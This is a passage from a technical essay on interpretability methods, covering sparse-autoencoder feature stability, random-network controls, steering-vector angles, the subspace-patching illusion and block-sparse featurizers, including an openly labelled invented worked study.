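A test of the rotation account has to start from small groups, because the span of all the unstable features is too large for its overlap to mean much. Decoder cosines are a poor way to form these groups, since the features that span a subspace may be at right angles to each other. Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they fire. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. They fit the Ising model

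p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. A positive Jᵢⱼ means that two features tend to fire together once the model has accounted for all the others, and a negative one means that they tend to exclude each other. Strong couplings of either sign can indicate a shared manifold. On nine features from three known manifolds, these couplings separated the manifolds clearly and decoder cosines did not. The method is less reliable under dilution, where a group has a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

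The following procedure combines this grouping with the controls for chance overlap.

1. Train at least 20 SAEs with different starting weights and data orders, and find the features that almost never recur.
2. In one run, group these features by their couplings. Keep only groups whose rank is at most about a tenth of the dimension.
3. Using half of the texts, find the same number of features in a second run that best predict the group's contribution to the reconstruction.
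4. Compute all the principal angles between the spans of the two groups, along with their mean squared cosine.
5. Compare the result with random subspaces of equal rank. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 for several hundred random groups of features with similar sizes and firing rates.
6. On the remaining texts, remove the first group's contribution from the reconstruction and insert the second group's. Measure the change in next-token loss, and compare it with the effect of inserting a random group's contribution.

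Step 5 repeats the search for a counterpart because choosing the best features from a large dictionary raises the overlap even for unrelated groups. Step 6 is necessary because two groups can span the same subspace and still respond to different inputs.

| Spans overlap more than the random groups' | Second group restores the loss | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The same subspace with other axes |
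| Yes | No | The same region of the space, used for different content |
| No | Yes | The second run represents the content along other, correlated directions |
| No | No | The direction is missing from the second group, or the first group is noise |

The first outcome would justify a claim about the subspace and might be a reason to use a block-sparse model, which selects whole subspaces instead of single directions. In the last case, the researcher can check whether removing the first group raises the loss. If it does, the second run has probably missed something that the network uses. The researcher should measure the loss on the tokens where the group is active and those shortly after them, because unstable features fire rarely and have small effects, so an average over all tokens could hide the difference.

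## What untrained-network controls and interventions can rule out

Researchers often justify their choice of direction by showing that a language model can describe what activates it, or that changing the activations along it changes the network's output. Both results are useful, but they are weak evidence for that exact axis. Features of an untrained network can also have accurate descriptions, and changing the activations along a direction 45 degrees from the best one can still work well.

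### Readable features in untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared TopK SAEs trained on Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs trained on four altered versions of the same models.

- One version had the model's starting weights, from before any training.
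- Another had Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- A third had the same noise but kept the trained token embeddings.
- The control kept all the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the activations no longer had a consistent relation to the text.

Much as in Paulo and Belrose's study, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9b, the accuracy curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. For Pythia-70m, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained model, but this gap was narrower in larger models.

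Many features of the randomised models were easy to describe because they responded to a single token, such as "papers" or "trainers". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations and do not decide between them. Text may already be a sparse mixture of many features, which random layers preserve. If an embedding is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, a random matrix W turns it into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same code but new directions. Alternatively, random layers may create sparsity themselves. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random MLP, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input was sparse.

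A good description therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature. The axis isn't necessarily arbitrary, though, because each token has a definite direction even in a random network, and an SAE might recover it reliably. Retraining the SAE with other seeds tests whether it does. In the untrained GPT-2 described earlier, almost no features recurred, but descriptions could still score well.

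### Random dictionaries in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder has fixed random directions and the encoder trains as usual. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder has fixed random directions, so training can change only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder.

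The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active per token. The probing columns show how accurately the best one or five features predict a labelled concept.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
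| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches trained SAEs on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines do match them, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure separately. Across three network layers and several types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing.

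The editing score also has a high baseline. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact (such as which country Paris is in) and how often it leaves other facts alone (such as the language people speak there). An edit that did nothing would fail on the first and succeed on the second, scoring about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore close to the score for no edit. At layer 19 of the same model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the near-tie there is uninformative.

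The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it is not fully random, because training can turn its directions toward real features. Suppose a decoder direction starts at r, perpendicular to a real feature f. Training can move it to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.8 with r, enough to meet the limit, and a cosine of 0.6 with f. The best match among 73,728 random directions in this space would have a cosine of only about 0.10 with f. Raising the minimum cosine with r to 0.95 caps the alignment with f at about 0.31. With that tighter limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, but editing fell only to 0.681 and probing to 0.637. Achieving these editing and probing scores seems to require little alignment between decoder directions and real features.

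Features of the soft-frozen SAE scored almost as high for their descriptions as those of the trained SAE (0.88 versus 0.90). But a description summarises when a feature fires, which depends mainly on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Descriptions are therefore better evidence about encoder directions than about the decoder directions that researchers usually compare and steer with.

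Trained SAEs outperform random controls most clearly on reconstruction. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the frozen-decoder control to embeddings of places on the Earth's surface. With 16 active features on one dataset, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, while the random dictionary left 47%. On another dataset, a dictionary of 1,024 random directions explained more variance than the first 16 principal components (0.78 against 0.70), because it could use a different 16 directions for each place. An SAE that beats PCA at equal sparsity may therefore do so because it can select different directions for each input, not because of the directions it learned.

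Scoring much higher than a random dictionary doesn't show that the learned axes are correct, because random directions are almost perpendicular to them. A closer comparison would be to rotate one small group of the learned features by 20 or 45 degrees within its own span, then retrain the encoder. If the scores stay the same, they give no reason to prefer the original axes.

### How the effect of a push depends on its angle

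In a steering experiment, let z be some measure of the output, such as the log odds of one answer over another, and let g be its gradient, the direction in which z is most sensitive. For a small push of length s along a unit direction d at angle t to g, the change in z is approximately

s g·d = s‖g‖ cos t.

| Angle from the most effective direction | Share of the maximum effect |
|---|---|
| 10° | 98% |
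| 20° | 94% |
| 30° | 87% |
| 45° | 71% |
| 60° | 50% |
| 90° | 0% |

Suppose a model's expression of arousal is most sensitive to a direction halfway between PC2 and PC3. Pushing along either component gives 71% of the maximum effect, so a researcher who tried only one of them could report that it controls arousal. Pushing in a direction 10 degrees off the most sensitive one reduces the effect by only 1.5%, which is difficult to detect when the outcome is a rating of generated text.

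A successful push rules out the possibility that the direction is unrelated to g. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with g, so pushing along it produces less than 2% of the maximum effect. As a control, researchers should push the same distance along random directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never determine a steering vector uniquely. If J is the matrix of derivatives of all the output logits, adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to a steering vector v leaves the output unchanged to first order. They tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random unit vector perpendicular to v changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they count as negligible.

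This result fits the cosine formula, but it is a weak test of the null-space argument. The added vectors were random, and a random vector has little effect on any one trait even if J has no null space. The amount of v also stayed fixed, whereas a fair comparison of two axes would fix the total length. The angle also depends on the length of v. Adding a perpendicular unit vector turns v by 45 degrees if v has length 1, but by only about 6 degrees if v has length 10.

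In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If both vectors steered sentiment through the component they share, they should have pushed sentiment in opposite directions. More likely, at least one of them had little effect. A test of equivalence should therefore first show that each vector changes the trait compared with no steering.

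#### Sweeping around a plane

A researcher can compare axes by pushing in many directions around the plane and recording both the intended effect and an unwanted one. Suppose the goal is to raise arousal without changing valence. Arousal responds most to pushes at 0 degrees and valence to pushes at 60 degrees, and their maximum effects are equal.

| Direction of the push | Effect on arousal | Effect on valence |
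|---|---|---|
| −60° | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| −30° | 0.87 | 0 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A push at 0 degrees changes arousal the most, while a push at −30 degrees keeps 87% of that effect and does not change valence. The two directions coincide only when the most sensitive directions for arousal and valence are perpendicular. The researcher therefore has to say whether the arousal axis is the direction that changes arousal the most or the one that changes it without changing valence.

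The side effect also locates an axis more precisely than the main effect does, because a cosine is flat at its peak and steepest where it crosses zero. Being 10 degrees off the peak reduces the main effect by 1.5%, while being 10 degrees off the zero produces 17% of the maximum side effect.

1. Choose the plane and a push length within the normal range of the activations.
2. On half the prompts, push in 24 directions, 15 degrees apart.
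3. Record the intended effect, the main unwanted effects and the loss on unrelated text.
4. Resample the prompts to get intervals for the angles of the peak and the zeros.
5. On the remaining prompts, compare the chosen axis with its neighbours in the plane and with random directions of the same length.

If the output depends linearly on the activations' position in the plane, the sweep will produce a smooth cosine with a single peak, whether or not any axis is special to the network's computation. The peak shows which direction affects the later layers most strongly, but ordinary inputs may never move the activations in that direction.

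### The subspace-patching illusion

Activation patching avoids arbitrary push lengths by copying activations from one input into the network's run on another. Subspace patching copies only the part along a chosen direction. If a and b are the activations on two inputs and v is a unit vector, patching a into b gives

b + (v·a − v·b)v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching an activation along one direction, using the value from another input, can succeed by opening a pathway that the network does not normally use. This needs a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. The two inputs' activations differ along the disconnected direction, so patching along the sum of the two directions also moves the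 activation along the dormant one, which changes the output.

Their toy network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then computes the output as 0 times the first entry, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output always equals x. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when we patch from x = 5 into x = 1.

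| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third entry, but it creates a hidden state that no input could produce.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the model must predict the recipient's name, Mary. Part of how the model does this depends on which name came first, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to that part. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. Patching between sentences with the names in opposite orders gave these reductions in the model's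 preference for the correct name.

| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect its output. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions should have changed nothing if that part was irrelevant, but it destroyed most of the effect. In the residual stream, the same kind of removal made little difference, and further tests supported the view that the direction there does carry the signal. A similar failure occurred when patching facts in the larger GPT-2 XL.

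Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Its neurons will usually contain some direction that varies with the signal and another that can write to the output. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This untrained control for interventions is good evidence that a patch can succeed without revealing anything the MLP learned.

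#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, agree that the phenomenon will be common but object to calling it an illusion. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the toy network's third entry, the direction that carries the signal. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching the remainder alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject the faithful direction.

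That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Patching along a direction requires a unit vector, and the remainder restores the full effect once we rescale it to length 1. But the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes after the same rescaling, because the toy network has a single output and both remainders point the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% and the faithful one 20%, although the faithful one should keep more. Either way, the test cannot tell the two directions apart in the toy network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

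Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a 46.7% shift is large for one component, since a few such components together could change the answer.

The main disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's mechanism. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other out, in which case DAS has separated them. Makelov and colleagues concede this is possible but doubt it happens in every MLP along the path. They also point out that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can put the illusory direction in the place of the faithful one. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes that some units, such as whole MLPs, are meaningful in their own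 right.

### How often a part exceeds the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often intervening on a trained direction changes the output more than copying the entire activation at the same place. They used DAS to train directions in the residual streams of six models with up to 1 billion parameters, across 78 tasks. The DAS intervention had a larger effect on the output than the whole-activation patch at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region.

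In 4,630 of those places, copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other region of the sentence. In 4,300 of them, DAS still had a positive effect that was significantly larger. These cases fit the pattern of the illusion, though the comparison doesn't establish the mechanism. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input and nine in ten below 43%. Still, these places were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended using DAS, so following that advice is not enough to avoid the problem.

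The geometry explains how a part can exceed the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. To first order, copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, while patching a unit direction d changes it by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

If w and Δ point the same way, a patch along a direction at angle t to them has cos² t of the whole patch's effect, so a direction 45 degrees off has 50%. If they point in different directions, the d with the largest effect lies halfway between them. For example, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1 and the patch along the halfway direction has an effect of 1.21. With w = (0, 1), the effects are 0 and 0.5, which is the simplest case of the illusion.

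More generally, when θ is the angle between w and Δ, the maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole effect. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median θ of about 80 degrees just before the output. The most effective direction is then about 40 degrees from both the typical change in the activation and the readout direction.

The training objective determines where in this range DAS ends up. With cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer, the effect just before the output was a median of 1.6 to 3.0 times the whole effect, depending on the model. Training DAS to match the whole effect instead, from the same starting directions, typically gave a result within 3% of it.

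Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report the effect of patching the whole activation beside the effect of any learned patch. If the learned patch has a larger effect, they recommend attributing the difference to the training objective. They also advise against treating a learned patch's effect as evidence that the network uses a location where patching the whole activation does nothing. This comparison catches inflated effects, but it doesn't identify the right axis. When all the input pairs share one gradient direction, patching along that direction and patching along the average change in the activation both reproduce the whole effect to first order, even though the two directions are typically 80 degrees apart.

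## Choosing what to claim and how to fix a basis

A finding can fail as a claim about an axis and still hold as a claim about a subspace. In that case, reporting the axis would overstate the result, and discarding the whole finding would lose the part that is sound. The procedure below is a way to find the strongest claim that the evidence supports.

### From result to claim

1. Name the kind of claim: about an axis, a subspace or geometry.
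2. Name the change that the claim has to survive, and set a pass mark before looking at the results.
3. Test the axis under that change.
4. If the axis fails, test the smallest subspace that contains it and the axes it mixes with.
5. Compare whatever passed with a null model, repeating every choice made in the original analysis.
6. Word the conclusion at the level that passed.

The right change in step 2 depends on how far the claim is meant to reach.

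| Scope of the claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| This network, on text of this kind | Documents |
| A concept, however people word it | Prompts |
| A concept throughout the network | Layers |
| What the activations determine, not one run of an SAE | Training seeds and data order |
| Models of this kind | Separately trained models |

Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing another. In Hollowell's study of emotion vectors, PC2 barely changed when the stories changed, but it often lost its link to arousal when the list of emotions changed.

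Step 4 needs a limit on the size of the subspace. A researcher who keeps adding dimensions will eventually pass the test, because the whole space reproduces perfectly. It is also safer to choose the subspace on one part of the data and test it on another.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a booking, in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair, they subtracted the negative version's activation from the positive version's, then averaged the differences over 155 events to get a sentiment axis. The average differences on 33 other events pointed in almost the same direction, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

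The axis therefore stays similar when the events change. But it accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, so sentiment is not a single direction in these models. The averages agree much better than the individual pairs because averaging cancels whatever is particular to one event.

Du and colleagues then removed the axis and looked for structure in the remainder. Differences with the same tone or audience still clustered more than they did with shuffled labels, and the subspaces for tone and audience recurred in separate sets of events. Two dimensions held 90% to 95% of the variation among the averages for the four tones or the four audiences. This is less impressive than it looks, because four centred averages span at most three dimensions, and the best two always hold at least two-thirds of the variation.

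### An invented study

Nobody ran the following study. It is an invented example, with numbers chosen to agree with the earlier formulas for sampling error.

A small transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream processes messages to a shop. A researcher averages the activations over each of 4,000 unrelated messages and runs PCA. The six leading eigenvalues are 12.0, 7.0, 6.8, 4.0, 2.0 and 1.95, and the other 58 are about 0.2. After reading the messages at the ends of each axis, the researcher drafts four claims:

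- PC1 is urgency.
- PC2 is politeness.
- PC4 separates questions from statements.
- PC5 and PC6 represent the season as a circle.

All four are about how this network represents messages of this kind, so the researcher splits the messages into halves and compares them. An axis or plane passes if it turns by less than 10 degrees between the two halves.

At two standard errors, the intervals 7.0 ± 0.31 and 6.8 ± 0.30 overlap, as do the intervals around 2.0 and 1.95. If two eigenvalues near 7 were exactly tied, their estimates would typically differ by about 0.28 in a sample of this size, which is more than the observed gap of 0.2. The researcher therefore treats each close pair as a plane.

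| Component | Angle between the halves' axes | Principal angles between the halves' planes |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 5° | – |
| PC2, with PC3 | 33° | 4° and 6° |
| PC4 | 7° | – |
| PC5, with PC6 | 27° | 5° and 7° |

In the first half, politeness ratings correlate at 0.50 with PC2 and 0.52 with PC3. In the second half, the correlations are 0.70 and 0.16. The best combination of the two components gives 0.72 in both halves, so the plane they span holds the same information about politeness, and only the axes have rotated.

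PC1 is stable and correlates at 0.62 with urgency ratings for 400 messages, but its scores correlate at 0.98 with the lengths of the activation vectors. After the researcher scales every vector to length 1 and reruns PCA, the best of the first six components correlates with urgency at only 0.11. Shuffled ratings produce a best correlation at least that high about one time in six.

PC4 correlates at 0.71 with whether a message asks a question, in both halves. The researcher wants the claim to cover questions in any wording, and so needs new messages as well as new samples. When 200 questions are rewritten without question marks ("I was wondering whether..."), their average PC4 score moves to the average for statements.

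**Season.** The weekly averages of PC5 and PC6 trace a loop over the year. The researcher makes 199 surrogate datasets in which each coordinate changes as smoothly from week to week as in the real data. Sixty of them give a loop at least as circular as the real one, so the p-value is 61/200, or about 0.31.

The researcher also trains five SAEs, each with 256 features, on all the tokens, using different seeds and data orders. The first SAE has 240 live features. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, 150 of these have a match in all four other runs, 54 in only some, and 36 in none. Five seeds are too few to conclude that any particular one of the 36 is unstable.

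One of the 150 features responds to refund requests, and its lowest cosine similarity across runs is 0.94. On labelled messages, it fires for 88% of refund requests but only 6% of those that mention a voucher. This gap appears in all five runs, and each time a narrower voucher feature fires on the voucher requests instead.

Five of the 36 unmatched features fire on order numbers. The groups that best replace them in the other runs span nearly the same subspace, with a mean squared cosine of 0.88, while 95% of random groups put through the same search score below 0.31. Removing the five features raises the loss on the affected tokens by 0.020, and inserting another run's group reverses 0.018 of that increase.

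| Draft claim | Outcome | What the researcher may say |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 is urgency | Stable, but vector length explains it | Urgent messages tend to have longer activation vectors |
| PC2 is politeness | The axis fails and the plane passes | Politeness is linearly readable from a stable plane |
| PC4 separates questions from statements | Passes on new messages, fails on rewritten ones | A stable axis tracks question marks |
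| PC5 and PC6 represent the season as a circle | The plane passes, but the loop does not beat the null | Activity in a stable plane varies smoothly with the date |
| The network has a refund feature | Recurs in five runs, but misses vouchers | SAEs of this design reliably find a direction for most refund requests |
| Five features represent order numbers | The features fail and their span passes | A stable five-dimensional subspace carries information about order numbers |
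| The other 31 unmatched features are meaningful | No counterpart found | Nothing beyond this one dictionary |

The study used a single network, so none of these statements extends to other models.

### Rotation criteria and labelled contrasts

When only a plane passes, a researcher can still choose axes within it, provided the report states the rule for choosing them. Jolliffe (1989), in *Rotation of Ill-Defined Principal Components*, recommends rotating only groups of components with nearly equal variances. In the invented study, rotating PC2 and PC3 by 45 degrees gives two axes that each have a variance of 6.9, with a correlation of magnitude 0.01 between them, so almost nothing is lost. Rotating PC1 and PC4 by the same angle gives two axes that each have a variance of 8, with a correlation of 0.5, and hides that PC1 had three times the variance of PC4.

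If the politeness plane contains two independent sources with heavy tails, Varimax should find nearly the same axes in each half of the messages. The researcher could then make a claim about an axis, on the stated assumption that such sources exist. Varimax can't identify axes for a loop, because for points spread evenly around a circle, the sum of the fourth powers of their coordinates is the same at every rotation.

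A description of a Varimax analysis is incomplete without the preprocessing steps and the number of components. Rohe and Zeng point out that R's standard Varimax function rescales every row before rotating, a step they omit. In their analysis of newspaper articles, they also dropped 12 of the 50 leading components before rotating because each was concentrated on a few articles. Changing the number of components can change all the rotated axes. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) presents a method that finds the axes one at a time but still needs independent, heavy-tailed factors.

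Labelled contrasts fix an axis more directly. As with the Assistant Axis, the researcher subtracts one class mean from another, and anyone with the same examples can recompute the result. But the axis also reflects every other difference between the classes. If the polite messages in a dataset are also longer, the axis will partly measure length. Du and colleagues limited this problem by writing both versions of each event in the same tone and for the same audience. Researchers also can't use this method to find concepts that nobody thought to label.

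### Constraining the dictionary

Several methods make SAEs more repeatable by restricting which dictionaries they can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to 1. To make this practical, it replaces the data with 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance away from its average.

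On the vision model DINOv2, matched directions from different runs of the relaxed version had a mean cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. Both explained about 89% of the variance. This comparison probably overstates the relaxed version's advantage. In the published code, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs with the same centres start from the same dictionary. The learned directions also share a component that holds about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK, and this larger shared component raises the cosines between unrelated entries. A chance level computed for each dictionary would show how much of the gap is real.

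The constraint did improve results on a test with known answers. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, passed them through the model and checked whether each type of object had its own feature. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.94, compared with 0.81 for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of object types, so TopK's score was not far above what a trivial answer would get.

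*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) removes a different freedom, the order of the features. It trains an SAE to reconstruct activations from only its first k features, with k varying during training, so the most useful features move to the front. The paper's theorem assumes that the true dictionary is already unique, so ordering does not resolve a rotation. The theorem also ranks features by how often they fire, whereas the training loss rewards reducing error. A feature that fires half as often as another but ten times as strongly would usually reduce the error more.

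On Gemma 2 2B, the ordered SAE kept a more consistent feature order than Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to a few nested groups of features. Its earliest features also recurred more reliably, but its later features recurred less reliably, so its overall average was lower. It also reconstructed slightly less well.

Penalising large weights is simpler. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, adding an L2 penalty to a TopK SAE for Pythia-70m raised the share of live features that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But at 40 active features per token, it also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of recurring features rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. The paper suggests that most of the benefit comes from having fewer features, but does not test a smaller SAE without the penalty.

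The same penalty seemed to double the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. Those rates leave out features that a language model could not describe, which made up 115 of the 300 features in the penalised sample and none in the unpenalised sample. Counting them as failures lowers the penalised rate to 8.0%.

Another approach is to combine several SAEs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, either join SAEs trained from different starting weights or train each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones. Both kinds of ensemble reconstructed activations better and were more stable than one SAE with the same total number of features. However, joining SAEs keeps every run's version of a feature, so it doesn't show which version is right. The pooling method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* selects the features that recur most.

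### Block-sparse featurizers

Instead of choosing axes, a researcher can make the subspace the basic unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and reconstruct an activation as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g,

where the rows of D_g are the directions in block g, and z_g holds their b coefficients. In two of their three designs, the featurizer keeps the k blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖ and sets the rest to zero. Rotating a block's directions and coefficients together preserves the coefficients' norm. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5. Neither the reconstruction nor the choice of blocks depends on the axes inside a block, so two runs can agree completely without agreeing on any single direction.

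On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also trained a 16-dimensional block on the image classifier InceptionV1. That block responded to curves at every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE features each responded to only a narrow range of orientations.

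One way to interpret a block is to use its norm to measure whether a concept is present, then run PCA on its contributions to describe how the concept varies. PCA's axes are unreliable when eigenvalues are close, and they are arbitrary when the contributions evenly fill a circle. In that case, the researcher can report the angle between two examples, which does not depend on the axes, or measure all angles from one named example.

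Blocks don't guarantee reproducibility either. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) built a synthetic dataset with 64 straight-line features and 64 curved ones, each occupying up to three dimensions. They trained featurizers with ten seeds, giving each featurizer 256 three-dimensional blocks, twice the number of features. A single block almost always recovered a line segment, sphere, helix or torus, but recovery of the other shapes varied from seed to seed. When a shape was split, it was nearly always between two blocks that covered almost perpendicular parts.

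Every shape fitted into one block in at least one of the ten runs, so the failures came from training, not the shapes. Jerpelea and Ananthram designed a selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together. On a harder dataset, in which features tended to occur together, the rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

A block that is too large can merge unrelated concepts. In some of these tests, one block absorbed three separate straight-line features. The subspace of a merged block may recur without corresponding to any single concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that even when a block is large enough for a whole concept, training may not put the whole concept in it, and uses labelled objects to guide training.

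### Reproducibility is not truth

Any of the methods above could be repeatable merely because it is restrictive. A program that ignores the data and always returns the same saved matrix would be perfectly stable across seeds, documents and prompts. Real methods can have milder forms of this problem.

- In the *Archetypal SAE* comparison, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds its directions from averages of data points, was the most stable of all, with a mean cosine of 0.933. It explained only 55% of the variance and had the lowest DINOv2 score on the collage test.
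- On synthetic data, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs matched each other with a mean cosine of 0.572 but matched the true dictionary at only 0.479. Part of what the runs shared was therefore error.
- ROTATE, the method that turns neuron weights towards high kurtosis, finds the same directions from different starting points. Avrahamy and colleagues nevertheless had to exclude certain poorly trained vocabulary tokens, because their extreme embeddings attract the search.

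Stability tests are still useful, even though the objection is correct. If an axis changes with the seed, the activations and the method don't determine it, so finding it in a single run is no evidence that it is special. Stability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a claim that rests on the method's output.

An unstable axis can still be the right one, because a single run out of five may have found a better solution than the others. The researcher would then need separate evidence for it, such as a clearly lower loss on held-out data or a match with labels not used in training.

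A stable axis needs the same kind of outside evidence. One option is to add a known direction to the activations on randomly chosen tokens, retrain the dictionary and check whether the new dictionary recovers that direction. Another is to use methods with different assumptions, since two methods that both build directions from data averages can share a bias. Interventions also help if they include nearby directions as controls.

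### When an arbitrary basis is good enough

Many practical uses don't need a special axis. Suppose the shop trains a linear classifier on PC2 and PC3 to detect abusive messages. Rotating the axes doesn't change its predictions, as long as the weights rotate too. Its usefulness depends on its accuracy on new messages, including those from people trying to evade it. Similarly, Nelson and colleagues' four SAEs detected labelled concepts almost equally well, although their features differed widely in stability.

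The basis has to stay fixed. Suppose a monitor flags any message that scores more than 2 standard deviations above average on PC2, and abusive messages average 3. If the scores are Gaussian, the monitor catches about 84% of abusive messages. If someone refits PCA on new messages and PC2 turns by 33 degrees within its plane, abusive messages average only 2.5 and the monitor catches about 70%. Keeping the original directions avoids this. Colleagues who compare explanations also need to use the same saved dictionary, or they could mistake a difference between two SAEs for a difference between two inputs.

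Similarly, if steering along a saved direction reliably changes the output without unwanted effects, it doesn't matter that another direction in the plane would have worked too.

The lack of a feature in one SAE's dictionary is weak evidence that the model does not represent a concept. If an SAE has no feature for deception, retraining it with another seed might produce one, or the information might be spread over a subspace that no single feature captures. A classifier trained on the full activations with labelled examples of deception is a better test, because its result does not depend on how one dictionary divides the space.
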